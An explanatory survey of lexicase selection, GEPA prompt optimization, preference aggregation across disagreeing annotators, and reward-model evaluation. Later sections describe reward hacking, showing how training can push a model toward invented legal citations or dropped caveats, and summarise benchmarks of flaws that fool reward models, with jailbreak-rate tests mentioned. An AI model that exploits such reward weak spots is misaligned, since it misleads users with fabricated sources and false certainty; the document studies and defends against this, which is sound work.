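The suspicion that specialists matter to lexicase selection's success came from a single run, in which a system was evolving a program to replace spaces with line breaks. Forty-five correct programs appeared in the same generation, all with the same parent. That parent and its own parent were both in the worst quarter of their generations by total error. Still, lexicase selection could work well for reasons unrelated to specialists.

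Helmuth and colleagues tested the idea in 2019 by removing specialists from the population. They used eight programming problems based on exercises from introductory textbooks, with 1,000 programs per generation and up to 300 generations. Before choosing parents, they sorted the population by total error and kept only the best X% as candidates, with X ranging from 10 to 100. A run counted as a success only if the final program passed all its training cases and a larger set of unseen ones.

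On all eight problems, lexicase selection succeeded less often when fewer programs could take part. Tournament selection did so on only two. This difference would be expected if tournaments rarely select programs with a high total error. A tournament of seven picks a parent from the worse half of the population only if all seven entrants come from that half, which has a probability of (1/2)⁷, or 0.8%. The measured rate was higher, at 3.3%, because many programs had the same total error. For lexicase selection, the rate was 7.9%. Lexicase selection therefore also took more than 90% of its parents from the better half, but it still succeeded less often when the other programs were removed.

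Removing programs can also make the population less varied, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of specialists. Variety and success both fell on seven of the eight problems. On the eighth, computing the average of a list of numbers, moderate filtering increased variety, but success still fell.

In an expanded 2020 version, *On the Importance of Specialists for Lexicase Selection*, Helmuth, Pantridge and Spector repeated the test with a better mutation method. The relationship held on five of the eight problems but disappeared on the other three, so specialists seem to matter less when the search has other ways of making progress.

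They also built a third selection method to check whether specialists help outside lexicase. It picks a random subset of the training cases, about 10% on average, and makes the program with the lowest total error on that subset the parent. A specialist can win whenever the subset happens to suit it. These are the successes in 100 runs on five of the eleven problems they tried, and in total:

| Problem | Tournament | Random subset | Lexicase |
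|---|---|---|---|
| Compare String Lengths | 3 | 45 | 32 |
| Replace Space with Newline | 41 | 88 | 87 |
| String Lengths Backwards | 27 | 62 | 94 |
| Vector Average | 32 | 72 | 88 |
| X-Word Lines | 0 | 1 | 61 |
| All eleven (1,100 runs) | 265 | 542 | 674 |

The random subsets doubled the number of successes over tournaments while still adding up errors, which is good evidence that giving specialists a chance helps. Lexicase had even more successes in total, though nearly half of its lead over the random subsets came from X-Word Lines alone. The benefit of random subsets disappeared when Helmuth and colleagues chose the best program from a tournament of seven instead of from the whole population. A specialist has to be in the tournament when its cases come up, and with seven places for 1,000 programs it usually isn't.

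### Averaging over a random tenth of the cases

Other researchers have found that selecting by average error can work as well as lexicase selection. Geiger, Briesch and colleagues (2025), in *Was Tournament Selection All We Ever Needed?*, compared tournaments, which use average error, with epsilon-lexicase selection on symbolic regression, the task of finding a formula that fits a set of numbers. They used three families of artificial problems and four real datasets, with 500 formulas per generation, 2,000 generations and 30 runs per setting. In some settings, each generation used only a random tenth of the training cases, or seven cases for the smallest datasets.

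Tournaments did significantly worse than epsilon-lexicase on two of the three artificial families when using all the cases, but did equally well at every noise level when using a random tenth of them. Epsilon-lexicase remained slightly ahead on the two smaller real datasets, while tournaments with sampling had the best median result on the two larger ones. Tournaments with sampling also took about 40% less time.

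This result shows that a search can get many of the benefits of lexicase by averaging over a changing sample of cases. It doesn't refute the argument for specialists, since using a different tenth of the cases in each generation also favours different candidates, and variety under tournament selection rose to about the same level as under epsilon-lexicase. Sampling also reduced overfitting, especially on larger problems, and stopped the formulas from growing so long. Geiger and colleagues limit their conclusion to symbolic regression and cite other work in which lexicase still beats tournaments on programming problems when both use sampling.

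Random sampling can miss rare failures. In the earlier set of 410 prompts, only 10 came from E, so a random tenth of the set would contain none of them about a third of the time. In those generations, selection could not distinguish a model that handles E from one that doesn't. Informed down-sampling picks cases on which the current population behaves differently, which should keep such prompts in the sample. On real regression data, however, it may oversample outliers, according to work that the 2026 survey describes.

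### GEPA, a prompt optimizer

The best-known relative of lexicase selection for language models is probably GEPA, which improves the instructions given to a model and leaves the model itself alone. The name stands for Genetic-Pareto. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe the following procedure:

1. Split the training examples into a feedback set and a selection set, and score the starting prompt on every example in the selection set.
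2. For each selection example, list the prompts with the highest score so far. Remove any prompt that another one dominates, meaning that the other does at least as well on every example and better on at least one.
3. Draw a parent from these lists, with a probability proportional to the number of examples on which it is among the best.
4. Run the parent on a few feedback examples. Show a language model the transcripts, the scores and any written feedback, such as error messages, and ask it to rewrite the prompt.
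5. If the new prompt has a better average on those few examples, score it on the whole selection set and add it to the pool.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the best average on the selection set.

If P, Q and R were prompts and the five categories were selection examples, GEPA would pick P 80% of the time, R 20% and Q never, the same as lexicase. The two methods' probabilities differ when candidates tie. GEPA's rule would pick program 4 in the survey's five-program example an eighth of the time, because it counts every tie for first place without breaking it.

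On six benchmarks, GEPA raised the average score of the open model Qwen3 8B from 45.2 to 54.9. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, reached 48.9 with about six times as many trial runs, although it beat GEPA on one set of competition maths problems.

Agrawal and colleagues tested the parent-drawing step separately by changing only how the procedure chose parents. They used four of the benchmarks: HotpotQA (questions that need several documents), IFBench (following precise instructions), HoVer (checking claims against documents) and PUPA (using an outside model without leaking private data). One alternative always extended the prompt with the best average. Another, beam search, kept the best four.

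| Benchmark | No optimization | Best average | Beam search | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.33 | 58.33 | 57.33 | 62.33 |
| IFBench | 36.90 | 30.44 | 36.39 | 38.61 |
| HoVer | 35.33 | 45.33 | 41.00 | 52.33 |
| PUPA | 80.82 | 85.45 | 81.08 | 91.85 |
| Mean | 48.84 | 54.89 | 53.95 | 61.28 |
| Gain in mean | – | +6.05 | +5.11 | +12.44 |

GEPA's gain was about twice that of either alternative. Agrawal and colleagues explain that a search that extends the candidate with the best average score tends to get stuck. In their example, such a search found one improvement and then used the rest of its budget trying to refine it, without success.

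The overall mean hides the loss in the IFBench row. Always extending the prompt with the best average raised the overall mean by 6 points but lowered the IFBench score by 6.5, so a user who cared about following instructions would have been better off with the original prompt. Each benchmark had its own optimization run, so no single prompt traded IFBench performance for gains on other benchmarks. Because the starting prompt stays in the pool, the prompt returned by the IFBench run must have averaged at least as well as the starting prompt on the selection set, and it did worse only on new questions.

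GEPA's sampling doesn't reliably prevent the score on one benchmark from falling while the average rises. With Qwen3 8B, an extended version that also merges prompts from different branches of the search scored 28.23 on IFBench, almost 9 points below the starting prompt, while its mean over all six benchmarks rose by 7.17 points. With GPT-4.1 Mini, the same version had the best IFBench score of all the methods.

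### The average in the last step

GEPA uses scores on single examples throughout the search but chooses its final prompt by average score. From a pool of P, Q and R, it would return P despite P's weakness in category E. Sampling by example makes the search more likely to find a better prompt than P, perhaps a descendant of P and R that handles all five categories. If the search doesn't find one, the final prompt will still have the weakness in E.

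The last step is easy to change. GEPA never deletes a prompt from its pool, even one it would no longer use as a parent, and it keeps every prompt's score on every selection example. A developer could therefore rank the pool by worst-group score, or by a mixture of that score and the mean, and select Q without any further runs. This wouldn't work in ordinary genetic programming, because Q would never have been a parent and would be gone after one generation.

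Choosing by category makes the choice noisier, and even the average over the whole selection set is fairly noisy. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, ran GEPA on two newer models. On a set of maths problems, it raised accuracy from 85.2% to 90.8% with DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 82.8% to 90.4% with Qwen3.8-27B. On HotpotQA, it helped neither model. With Qwen, it returned the starting prompt. With DeepSeek, it gained 1.3 points on the selection set but lost 0.8 points on new questions, a loss too small to distinguish from chance.

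They estimated how large a gain luck alone would produce. If an optimizer compares k equally good prompts on n examples and keeps the best, the expected apparent gain is roughly

(σ/√n) × √(2 ln k),

where σ is the standard deviation of the difference between two prompts' scores on the same example. The DeepSeek run on HotpotQA had n = 100, k = 9 and σ = 0.181, which gives 3.8 points, three times the gain that GEPA actually found. If those 100 examples were split into five categories of 20 with the same σ, the figure for each category would be 8.5 points. The formula treats the prompts as independent, which they aren't, so it is only a rough guide. But it suggests that a final choice by worst category needs a much larger selection set, or a fresh set of examples for the few prompts that reach the final round.

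### Costs and limits

**Running time.** With N candidates and T cases, choosing a full generation of parents by lexicase selection takes on the order of N²T comparisons at worst, while tournament selection takes NT steps. For 1,000 programs and 100 cases, that is 100 million comparisons versus 100,000 steps. Lexicase usually needs far fewer comparisons than this because most selections finish before using every case. In the 2020 experiments, selections rarely used more than 25 of the 100 or more cases, and often used fewer than 10.

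DALex, one of several faster approximations of lexicase selection, gives the cases random weights in each draw and picks the candidate with the best weighted average. A draw behaves like strict lexicase when the weights are so uneven that one case dominates, and like selection by the mean when they are nearly equal. R can win a draw when the random weights give E 60% or more of the total.

With language models, selection takes almost no time compared with producing the scores, because the model must write at least one response for each cell in the matrix. GEPA used most of its runs to score prompts on the selection set.

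**Redundant cases.** The number of cases in each category still affects lexicase selection. Suppose testers write ten near-identical versions of the tests for A, B, C and D but only one for E. The matrix then has 41 columns, E comes first in one draw out of 41, and R's chance of being selected falls from 20% to 2.4%. In a generation of 100 parents, R would have an 8% chance of never being selected.

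Hernandez, Saini and Moore (2024), in *Lexicase Selection Parameter Analysis*, measured this effect in an artificial problem with 100 cases, where a candidate can score on only one case at a time and the goal is to keep a good specialist for each. Every run was limited to 1.5 billion evaluations. A population of 5,000 kept all 100 specialists and brought each one close to the maximum score. With 100 or 200 duplicate cases added, fewer specialists came close to the maximum score.

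**Population size.** Smaller populations lost many of the specialists because they make fewer draws per generation, so some cases never come first. But when the goal was to improve one all-round candidate, populations of 50 and 100 did best, because the same budget allowed more generations. With 400 duplicate cases, the population of 5,000 could run for only 600 generations and fell behind the population of 1,000. A prompt search's pool of ten or twenty candidates is far smaller than any of these populations, so it will probably lose some specialists by chance.

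A score from a single run can make an ordinary candidate look like a specialist. Suppose nine equally good prompts each have a 10% chance of passing some hard example. The chance that at least one passes is 61%, and the search will treat any that pass as having a rare strength. Running each example several times would help, but it would take several times as much compute. Another remedy is to compare candidates on small batches of cases instead of single ones. In some genetic programming studies, this produced programs that did better on new cases.

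Grading errors harm lexicase selection less than they harm a tail average. If 2 of 100 cases have wrong labels and each draw uses 10 cases, about 19% of draws will include at least one mislabeled case, and the rest will be unaffected.

### Uses in generative models

Geiger and colleagues found 299 papers that used or studied lexicase selection between 2012 and 2025, including 56 from 2025. Most concern programming problems or symbolic regression, but researchers have also used it to train neural networks, and at least one group has applied it to human preferences. Geiger and colleagues describe it as underexplored in evolutionary searches where a language model writes the new candidates. Such searches tend to settle too early on mediocre solutions, and researchers have mostly responded by keeping an archive of the best candidate of each kind. Red-teamers also use this approach for adversarial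 prompts.

One recent use of lexicase selection is in *MGPO* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trains a model with 4 billion parameters to predict the three-dimensional structures of proteins. During reinforcement learning, *MGPO* mutates the model's predictions and trains the model on the results. It implements nine ways of deciding which mutants survive, including epsilon-lexicase. The test cases for epsilon-lexicase are the separate parts of the reward, such as two measures of how closely a structure matches the real one, plus a score for novelty. Epsilon-lexicase isn't the default, and the main results come from a method that groups similar mutants together.

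Those results are still relevant to averaging. Reinforcement learning of this kind encourages outputs that score above some average and discourages those below it. Zhang and colleagues found that with one average for all mutants, training often discouraged a mutant that was better than others of its structural type because that type scored poorly overall. Late in training, this happened to 26% of mutants. When they compared each mutant with the average for its own type, accuracy on one standard measure rose from 0.715 to 0.743, and the share of proteins for which the model lost more than half the variety in its predictions fell from 25.6% to 5.8%.

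## Collecting and combining people's preferences

Developers usually fit one reward model to all the preference pairs (recorded choices between two responses), including pairs from people who disagree with each other. Lexicase selection could instead treat each pair as a separate test case.

### From choices to a reward

The usual method relies on the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each response a has a score u(a), and that people choose a over b with probability

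P(a over b) = exp(u(a)) / ( exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b)) ).

The predicted probability that a person chooses a over b depends only on the difference between their scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when a leads by 1 and 88% when a leads by 2. To train a reward model, the developer adjusts its scores to minimize the average of −log P(chosen over rejected), which makes the recorded choices as likely as possible. If 80% of people choose a over b, the best-fitting lead for a is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39.

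Under this model, the 20% who chose b have the same tastes as everyone else and happened to choose the other way. But the data would look the same if 80% of people always chose a and 20% always chose b. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that when groups have different preferences, a single reward model fits the average of their choice probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the data. It also proves a minimum distance between this merged reward and a group's own reward. The minimum grows as the group's preferences become more unusual and its share of the data shrinks.

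### A majority with little at stake

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes an assistant that helps students apply to college. Its developer asks users whether they prefer responses with or without information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and would rather read about something else.

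Suppose the groups and their stakes are as follows:

| Group | Share of users | Effect of leaving the grant out | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 80% | +1 | Leave it out |
| Lower income | 20% | −20 | Include it |

Leaving the grant out has a mean effect of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 20 = −3.2, so it does more harm than good. But it still wins 80% of the comparisons and gets a reward 1.39 higher, so the developer trains the assistant to leave the grant out.

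More data wouldn't help, because every comparison would come out the same if poorer students lost only 2 points instead of 20. The mean effect would then be +0.4, and leaving the grant out would be better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method that uses only comparisons can always rank responses by their mean value to people.

Asking people to score each response would avoid this problem in principle, because ordinary regression on such scores converges to the mean. But people use scales differently, and anyone can exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

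### Hidden context and the Borda count

Hidden context is anything that affects people's preferences but isn't recorded in the data, such as their income or the instructions given to annotators (the people who label the data). In HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, half of the comparisons come from people who picked the more helpful response and half from people who picked the less harmful one. A reward model trained on both halves has no information about which instruction each person followed.

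Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning ranks responses by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory that here equals a response's average probability of winning against the others. When the reward model fits the data best, its predicted average win rate for each response equals the actual one, because otherwise changing that response's score would improve the fit. Responses with higher average win rates therefore get higher scores. The proof assumes that every pair of responses is equally likely to be compared and that the reward model can give any response any score.

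The Borda count can pick a different winner than a majority vote. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses X, Y, Z and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X. Then X beats each of the others 60% of the time. Y beats X only 40% of the time but always beats Z, for an average of 70%, so Y gets the highest reward although most people prefer X. If the developer had left out Z, X would have come first.

The 60% could also make X win by falsely claiming to rank the responses X, Z, Y, which would lower Y's average to 40%. Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count rewards this kind of misreporting, and preference learning has the same weakness.

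The learned ranking generally matches the ranking by mean value when hidden context adds the same kind of independent random variation to every response, as simple inattention might. In the Pell Grant case, the two rankings can differ because income affects the value of one particular response.

### Scores with a spread

In distributional preference learning, the reward model gives each response a range of possible scores. One version uses a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, so that

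P(a over b) = Φ( (μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version, called categorical, assigns probabilities to a fixed set of evenly spaced scores. Both train on ordinary comparisons. A wide spread suggests that judgements of the response depend on something missing from the data, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind won't necessarily narrow it.

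Siththaranjan and colleagues measure the effect over a whole dataset by dividing the variance of the mean scores by the total variance, which also includes the spread of scores within each response. With the normal version, this ratio was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on both together. With the categorical version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The lower ratios on the combined data show that the method detected the mixture. However, a developer would need a baseline to interpret a single ratio, because 0.53 came from the combined data in the normal version but from the harmlessness data alone in the categorical version.

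The spread also allows a more cautious choice between responses. Suppose a safe response has a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and a harmful but helpful one has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Choosing by the mean would select the harmful response, but choosing by the 1st percentile (μ − 2.33σ) would select the safe one, which scores −0.2 compared with −1.5. This applies a tail rule, like those used for test scores, to the possible scores of a single response.

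### Lexicase selection on preference pairs

Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, preserve disagreement in another way. Their method, Pareto Optimal Preference Learning (POPL), maintains a population of reward models and applies lexicase selection to it, using each preference pair as a test case. A reward model passes a pair if it scores the chosen response higher. If none of the remaining models passes, the algorithm skips that pair, since it probably contradicts an earlier one. Different shuffles of the pairs favour people with different views. The algorithm then adds random noise to the selected models and repeats the process.

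POPL can be used without knowing who belongs to which group or how many groups there are. Its population of complete reward models can also show whether two responses that each score low for 20% of people score low for the same people. Distributional learning loses this information because it learns a separate spread of scores for each response.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tested POPL on HH-RLHF with a reward model built on the 2023 language model Llama 2 7B. They changed only the reward model's last layer, ran 100 generations with a population of 1,000, and sampled 100 of the final reward models. Jailbreak prompts are written to trick a model into giving a harmful response. The jailbreak rate below is the share of these prompts for which the reward model scored the harmful response above the safe one. Helpfulness is the share of ordinary test pairs for which it scored the human-chosen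 response higher.

| Method | Training data | Jailbreak rate (%) | Helpfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpful only | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Standard | Harmless only | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| Standard | Both | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| Normal distribution, mean | Both | 30.5 | 68.4 |
| Normal distribution, 1st percentile | Both | 20.3 | 66.4 |
| Categorical, mean | Both | 32.1 | 66.2 |
| Categorical, 1st percentile | Both | 13.4 | 66.2 |
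| POPL, mean | Both | 17.6 | 66.1 |
| POPL, 10th percentile | Both | 15.0 | 65.7 |

POPL had the lowest jailbreak rate of the methods that used a mean score, though its helpfulness was about two points lower than with standard training. When both methods used a low percentile instead, the categorical method did slightly better than POPL on both measures, but they used different percentiles, so the comparison isn't exact. The difference in jailbreak rates, 13.4% against POPL's 15.0%, is also tiny. All the published jailbreak rates fit a test of 187 prompts, and if the test was that size, the difference is three prompts. The drop from 25.1% with standard training to 17.6% with POPL's mean score would be 14 prompts.

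These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. The jailbreak prompts also date from 2023, and the experiment didn't include training a chatbot on the resulting rewards, so the rates don't measure how often a deployed assistant would have complied. But the experiment showed that lexicase selection could recover some of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness without labels. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues list the method's reliance on random changes instead of gradients as a limitation.

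### Training for the worst-off group

A developer who knows the groups can train for the one the model serves worst. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply group DRO to preference pairs. (They abbreviate their method to GRPO, but it has nothing to do with the more common reinforcement learning method of that name.) It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. For a chosen response w and a rejected response l, the DPO loss is

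−log σ( β [ log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l)) ] ),

where π and π₀ are the response's probabilities under the current and the starting model, σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. This is the Bradley-Terry loss with the rise in a response's log-probability, multiplied by β, as its reward. Ramesh and colleagues compute the loss for each group and raise the weight of groups with high losses.

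Every preference pair needs a group label, and the prompt must also include the group. The trained model can therefore answer different groups differently, which avoids much of the conflict but requires knowing which group is asking.

The main test used survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan to train Gemma-2B, a small open model. Compared with ordinary training, the method improved both loss and accuracy for the worst-off country and narrowed the gap between countries. If Ramesh and colleagues numbered the countries in the order they list them, Egypt and Japan started out worst and Japan had the most data, in which case giving small groups more weight would not have fixed the problem. The test always used each country's most popular answer as the preferred one, so it captured disagreement between countries but not within them. Ramesh and colleagues add that the method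 offers little benefit when groups are balanced and similarly difficult, and that it can reduce average performance.

MaxMin-RLHF, the method of Chakraborty and colleagues, doesn't need group labels. It needs to know which annotator made each comparison, and the developer must choose the number of groups. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with one reward model per group.
2. Assign each annotator to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices.
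3. Retrain each reward model on the choices of its assigned annotators, and repeat from step 2 until the groups settle.
4. Find the group whose reward model gives the language model the lowest average score, train the language model briefly to raise that score, and repeat this step.

Chakraborty and colleagues first measured how a single reward model affects a minority, using annotators simulated by GPT-4. The last column is calculated from their results, weighting the two groups by their shares of the training data.

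| Majority : minority | Majority accuracy (%) | Minority accuracy (%) | Equal weights (%) | Training weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8 | 70.4 | 68.6 | 68.6 |
| 2:1 | 72.8 | 48.8 | 60.8 | 64.8 |
| 6:1 | 72.4 | 45.2 | 58.8 | 68.5 |
| 10:1 | 71.6 | 42.0 | 56.8 | 68.9 |

When the majority outnumbered the minority 10:1, the reward model agreed with the minority less often than chance. A developer who tested it on data with the same mix would measure 68.9% agreement overall, slightly higher than with balanced groups.

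They then trained Tulu2-7B, an open language model, and had GPT-4 compare its responses with those of the original model on 50 questions. Judged by the minority's preferences, MaxMin-RLHF won 56% to 60% of comparisons across three pairs of groups, while a single reward model trained on 10:1 data won 45% or 46%. The majority lost nothing. But MaxMin-RLHF seems to have learned its rewards from evenly split annotators, so the single reward model trained on 1:1 data is the fairer comparison. MaxMin-RLHF beat that model's win rate for the minority by 2 to 8 points. Real annotators are also unlikely to fall into two groups as neatly as simulated ones.

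### Disagreement behind majority labels

Developers often collect a few labels for each item and keep only the majority label for training. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, examined what this discards, using DICES, a dataset of 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by 123 people. For each demographic group, they fitted a short set of readable rules to predict which conversations most of the group called unsafe, then compared these rules with a set fitted to the overall majority. Most groups had distinct rules that identified conversations the group called unsafe but the overall majority called safe. Training on the majority labels alone would give a model no information about these objections.

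Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, measured a similar effect for AI-generated images. They collected ratings of 1,000 images and their prompts from 637 people, then simulated the small panels that developers typically use. Each simulation compared a panel of five ratings from one group with a panel of five from everyone else. Of the 450 images in the bias category, panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 that the other panel would probably pass. That is about 6%, but the share would probably be lower in ordinary data, because Rastogi and colleagues deliberately picked images that earlier raters had disagreed about.

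Ratings vary widely within these groups. A Black rater gave a higher harm score than a White rater 57% of the time, not much more than chance. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) found that demographics predicted ratings only weakly in the DICES conversations, even though the raters disagreed a lot. Training for the worst-off demographic group would therefore miss much of the disagreement, which is a reason to group annotators by their choices, as MaxMin-RLHF does, or not to group them at all.

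### Telling disagreement from error

Some dissenting labels may be mistakes rather than minority views, and POPL can't tell the two apart. A method that trains for the worst-off group has the same problem if one group contains the careless annotators.

With few labels per item, nobody can tell real disagreement from mistakes. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels with three annotators per post, acknowledges that a 2–1 split could come from one person misreading the post. If everyone would agree after careful reflection, but each person independently made a mistake 10% of the time, three annotators would still split 2–1 on 27% of posts. With 123 annotators, the same error rate would produce about 12 dissenters per item, and 40 would be almost impossible by chance.

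Asking the same person twice gives different information. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write a label as

label = true value + item difficulty + annotator's tendency + momentary noise.

When many people label the same item, their labels show how contested it is, while a person's tendencies show up across the many items they label. Having the same person label the same item again isolates momentary noise. In the example, someone who dissented by accident would switch sides 90% of the time on a second reading, while someone with a real minority view would usually give the same label again.

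Annotators can be consistent and still be wrong. Some DICES annotators regularly labelled conversations unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although the instructions asked them to judge only the chatbot's response, and they would probably do so again. Oesterling and colleagues found this mistake by reading the rules fitted to each annotator. Other annotators objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, a case the instructions didn't clearly cover. Training annotators better would fix the misreading, but the developer has to decide the policy on changing the subject.

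Chew and colleagues also allow the true value to differ between people, and offer a test of whether a task looks more like one with a shared answer or one where the answer varies by person. If the task is to judge whether a joke is offensive, for example, the developer may want to measure stable personal differences.

Developers can also keep every label without separating errors from differences of opinion. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, collected ratings from 1,095 people in the US and Germany and trained seven models on them. Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity about 53% more than using majority votes. But it also gave the models more training data (5,475 ratings, compared with at most one majority label for each of 1,761 responses), which may explain some of the improvement.

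## Training and testing a reward model

A developer trains the reward model on most of a set of preference pairs and tests it on the rest, or on a public benchmark. The model's accuracy is the share of test pairs in which it scores the better response higher, and guessing would give 50%. Benchmark builders usually sort the pairs into subsets such as maths, chat and safety, then average the results into a single number used to rank models on a leaderboard.

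A reward model's overall accuracy on pairs of responses can hide subsets where it does poorly, and even its accuracy on one subset doesn't measure how large its mistakes are. Scoring the worse response 0.01 higher than the better one counts as the same error as scoring it 5 higher, but the larger mistake does far more damage in training.

### What training does with a weak spot

The responses in a test are fixed, whereas a language model in training changes what it writes to get more reward. Developers commonly train it to maximize the average of

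r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ),

where r is the reward for response y to prompt x. As in direct preference optimization, π is the current model, π₀ is the starting model, and a larger β keeps the two closer together. The best solution gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β).

Suppose 1% of the starting model's answers to legal questions contain an invented citation, and the reward model scores those answers 1 point higher than all the others. Training then multiplies the odds of an invented citation by exp(1/β). If β is 0.2, that is a factor of 148, and the share of answers with invented citations rises from 1% to 60%. If β is 0.1, it rises to 99.6%. Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses, without any training, has a similar effect. With 100 responses to choose from, there is a 63% chance that at least one contains an invented citation and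 that the highest-scoring response is therefore one that does.

Reward hacking occurs when a language model earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. A subset's share of the test cases is almost useless for predicting how bad the result will be. The severity depends on how much the reward model overrates flawed responses in that subset and whether the language model ever produces them. Poor accuracy on a subset can therefore be harmless if the language model never writes that kind of response, but few developers can be sure of that in advance.

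### Thirteen ways to fool a reward model

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces RewardHackBench, a benchmark for finding such weak spots. It has 1,203 pairs, each with a sound answer and a flawed one, sorted into 13 types of flaw. Of these pairs, 784 concern law, policy or compliance. Two New York attorneys wrote or revised the questions and sound answers, GPT-5-mini rewrote each sound answer to add one flaw, and three law students reviewed the pairs. The flawed answers are on average only 1% longer, so a reward model gains little by preferring short or long answers. The other 419 pairs come from an older benchmark, RewardBench, and cover general requests.

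Liu and colleagues tested eight open reward models on 967 of the pairs and kept the rest for a repair method. The average pools all 967 pairs.

| Reward model | Average (%) | Worst type of flaw | Accuracy on it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 8B | 84.07 | Padding with legal jargon | 60.87 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2 3B | 82.83 | Irrelevant extra citations | 65.67 |
| InternLM2-reward 20B | 79.94 | Part of a legal test missing | 61.43 |
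| GRM-Llama-3.2 3B | 74.15 | Caveats removed | 21.43 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM 8B | 71.77 | Caveats removed | 40.00 |
| RM-Mistral 7B | 71.04 | Hand-written distractors | 43.48 |
| InternLM2-reward 1.8B | 70.01 | Answer to an altered instruction | 45.65 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3 0.6B | 67.53 | Invented sources | 33.87 |

Every model scored below 70% on at least one type, and five scored below 50%. GRM's 21.43% means it got 15 of 70 pairs right. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 13% to 32%, so chance doesn't explain the low score. GRM consistently gives higher scores to legal answers without words like "likely" and "generally", and a language model trained on its scores would probably learn to sound certain. Those 70 pairs are only 7% of the test, so getting all of them right would have raised GRM's average by less than 6 points.

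Ranking by the worst type instead of the average would put the 3B Skywork model first and move GRM from fourth place to last. Some types were also too easy to be useful for comparing the models. Six of the eight models scored 100% on answers that reversed the burden of proof, which raised their averages.

### Editing the reward head

The repair that Liu and colleagues propose, also called HARVE, needs no further training. In these models the reward is r = w · h, where h is a list of numbers representing the prompt and response, and w is a list of weights called the reward head. The method changes only w:

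1. Find the three or four legal types on which the reward model does worst in the training pairs.
2. For each type, take the pairs that fool the model, and average the difference between h for the flawed response and h for the sound one. This gives one direction per type.
3. Remove the part of w that lies along these directions, using w_new = w − αPw, where P projects onto the space they span and α sets the strength of the edit.

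Using only the pairs that the reward model ranks incorrectly isolates what it wrongly rewards, but leaves so little data that some directions come from just three pairs.

In the published table, the eight models' average accuracy on the targeted types rose from 62.3% to 86.2%. This gain of 23.9 points is slightly larger than the 21.1 points that Liu and colleagues state. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same pairs, mixed with general preference data, reached 69.6% at best. The problem also seems to involve more than a general preference for polished writing. In a separate test, removing only a shared style direction lowered accuracy on the targeted types by 0.8 points on average, while removing the full directions raised it by 16.7 points.

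The results after the repair are also averages over several types, but they show that the repair worked on the worst failure in the benchmark, pairs with caveats removed. On the three types that involve flattery, false caution or missing caveats, GRM went from 136 correct pairs out of 210 to 188. Even if it got all 140 pairs of the other two types right, it must have passed at least 48 (69%) of the 70 pairs with caveats removed.

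The repair did much less for weaknesses it didn't target. The smaller InternLM2 model was worst at spotting answers to an altered instruction, a type found in the general pairs that Liu and colleagues reserved for testing. Its accuracy on the two types of off-topic answer together rose only from 52.2% to 55.3%. Across all untargeted types, accuracy rose for five models and fell by up to 1.9 points for the other three, although Liu and colleagues write that it rose for all eight. On RM-Bench, another test of reward models, GRM's overall score rose from 53.0% to 56.6% while its maths score fell from 36.2% to 28.9%. Nobody has yet trained a language model on these edited rewards, so it is not known whether the repair survives optimization.

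### RewardBench 2

The best-known general benchmark of this kind is probably the successor to RewardBench, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *REWARDBENCH 2*, built from 1,865 prompts. About 70% of these are real user requests that had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. It has six subsets:

| Subset | Prompts | What the reward model must do |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Spot false statements |
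| Precise instruction following | 160 | Check constraints such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Math | 183 | Find the correct solution |
| Safety | 450 | Judge whether a response rightly complies or refuses |
| Focus | 495 | Prefer on-topic answers |
| Ties | 102 | Treat equally correct answers alike |

In every subset except Ties, the reward model must score one good response above three bad ones, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy. A Ties prompt, such as one asking for a colour of the rainbow, has several right answers. The Ties score combines two tests, whether every right answer scores above every wrong one and whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. It therefore reflects some of the information about the size of score differences that plain accuracy ignores.

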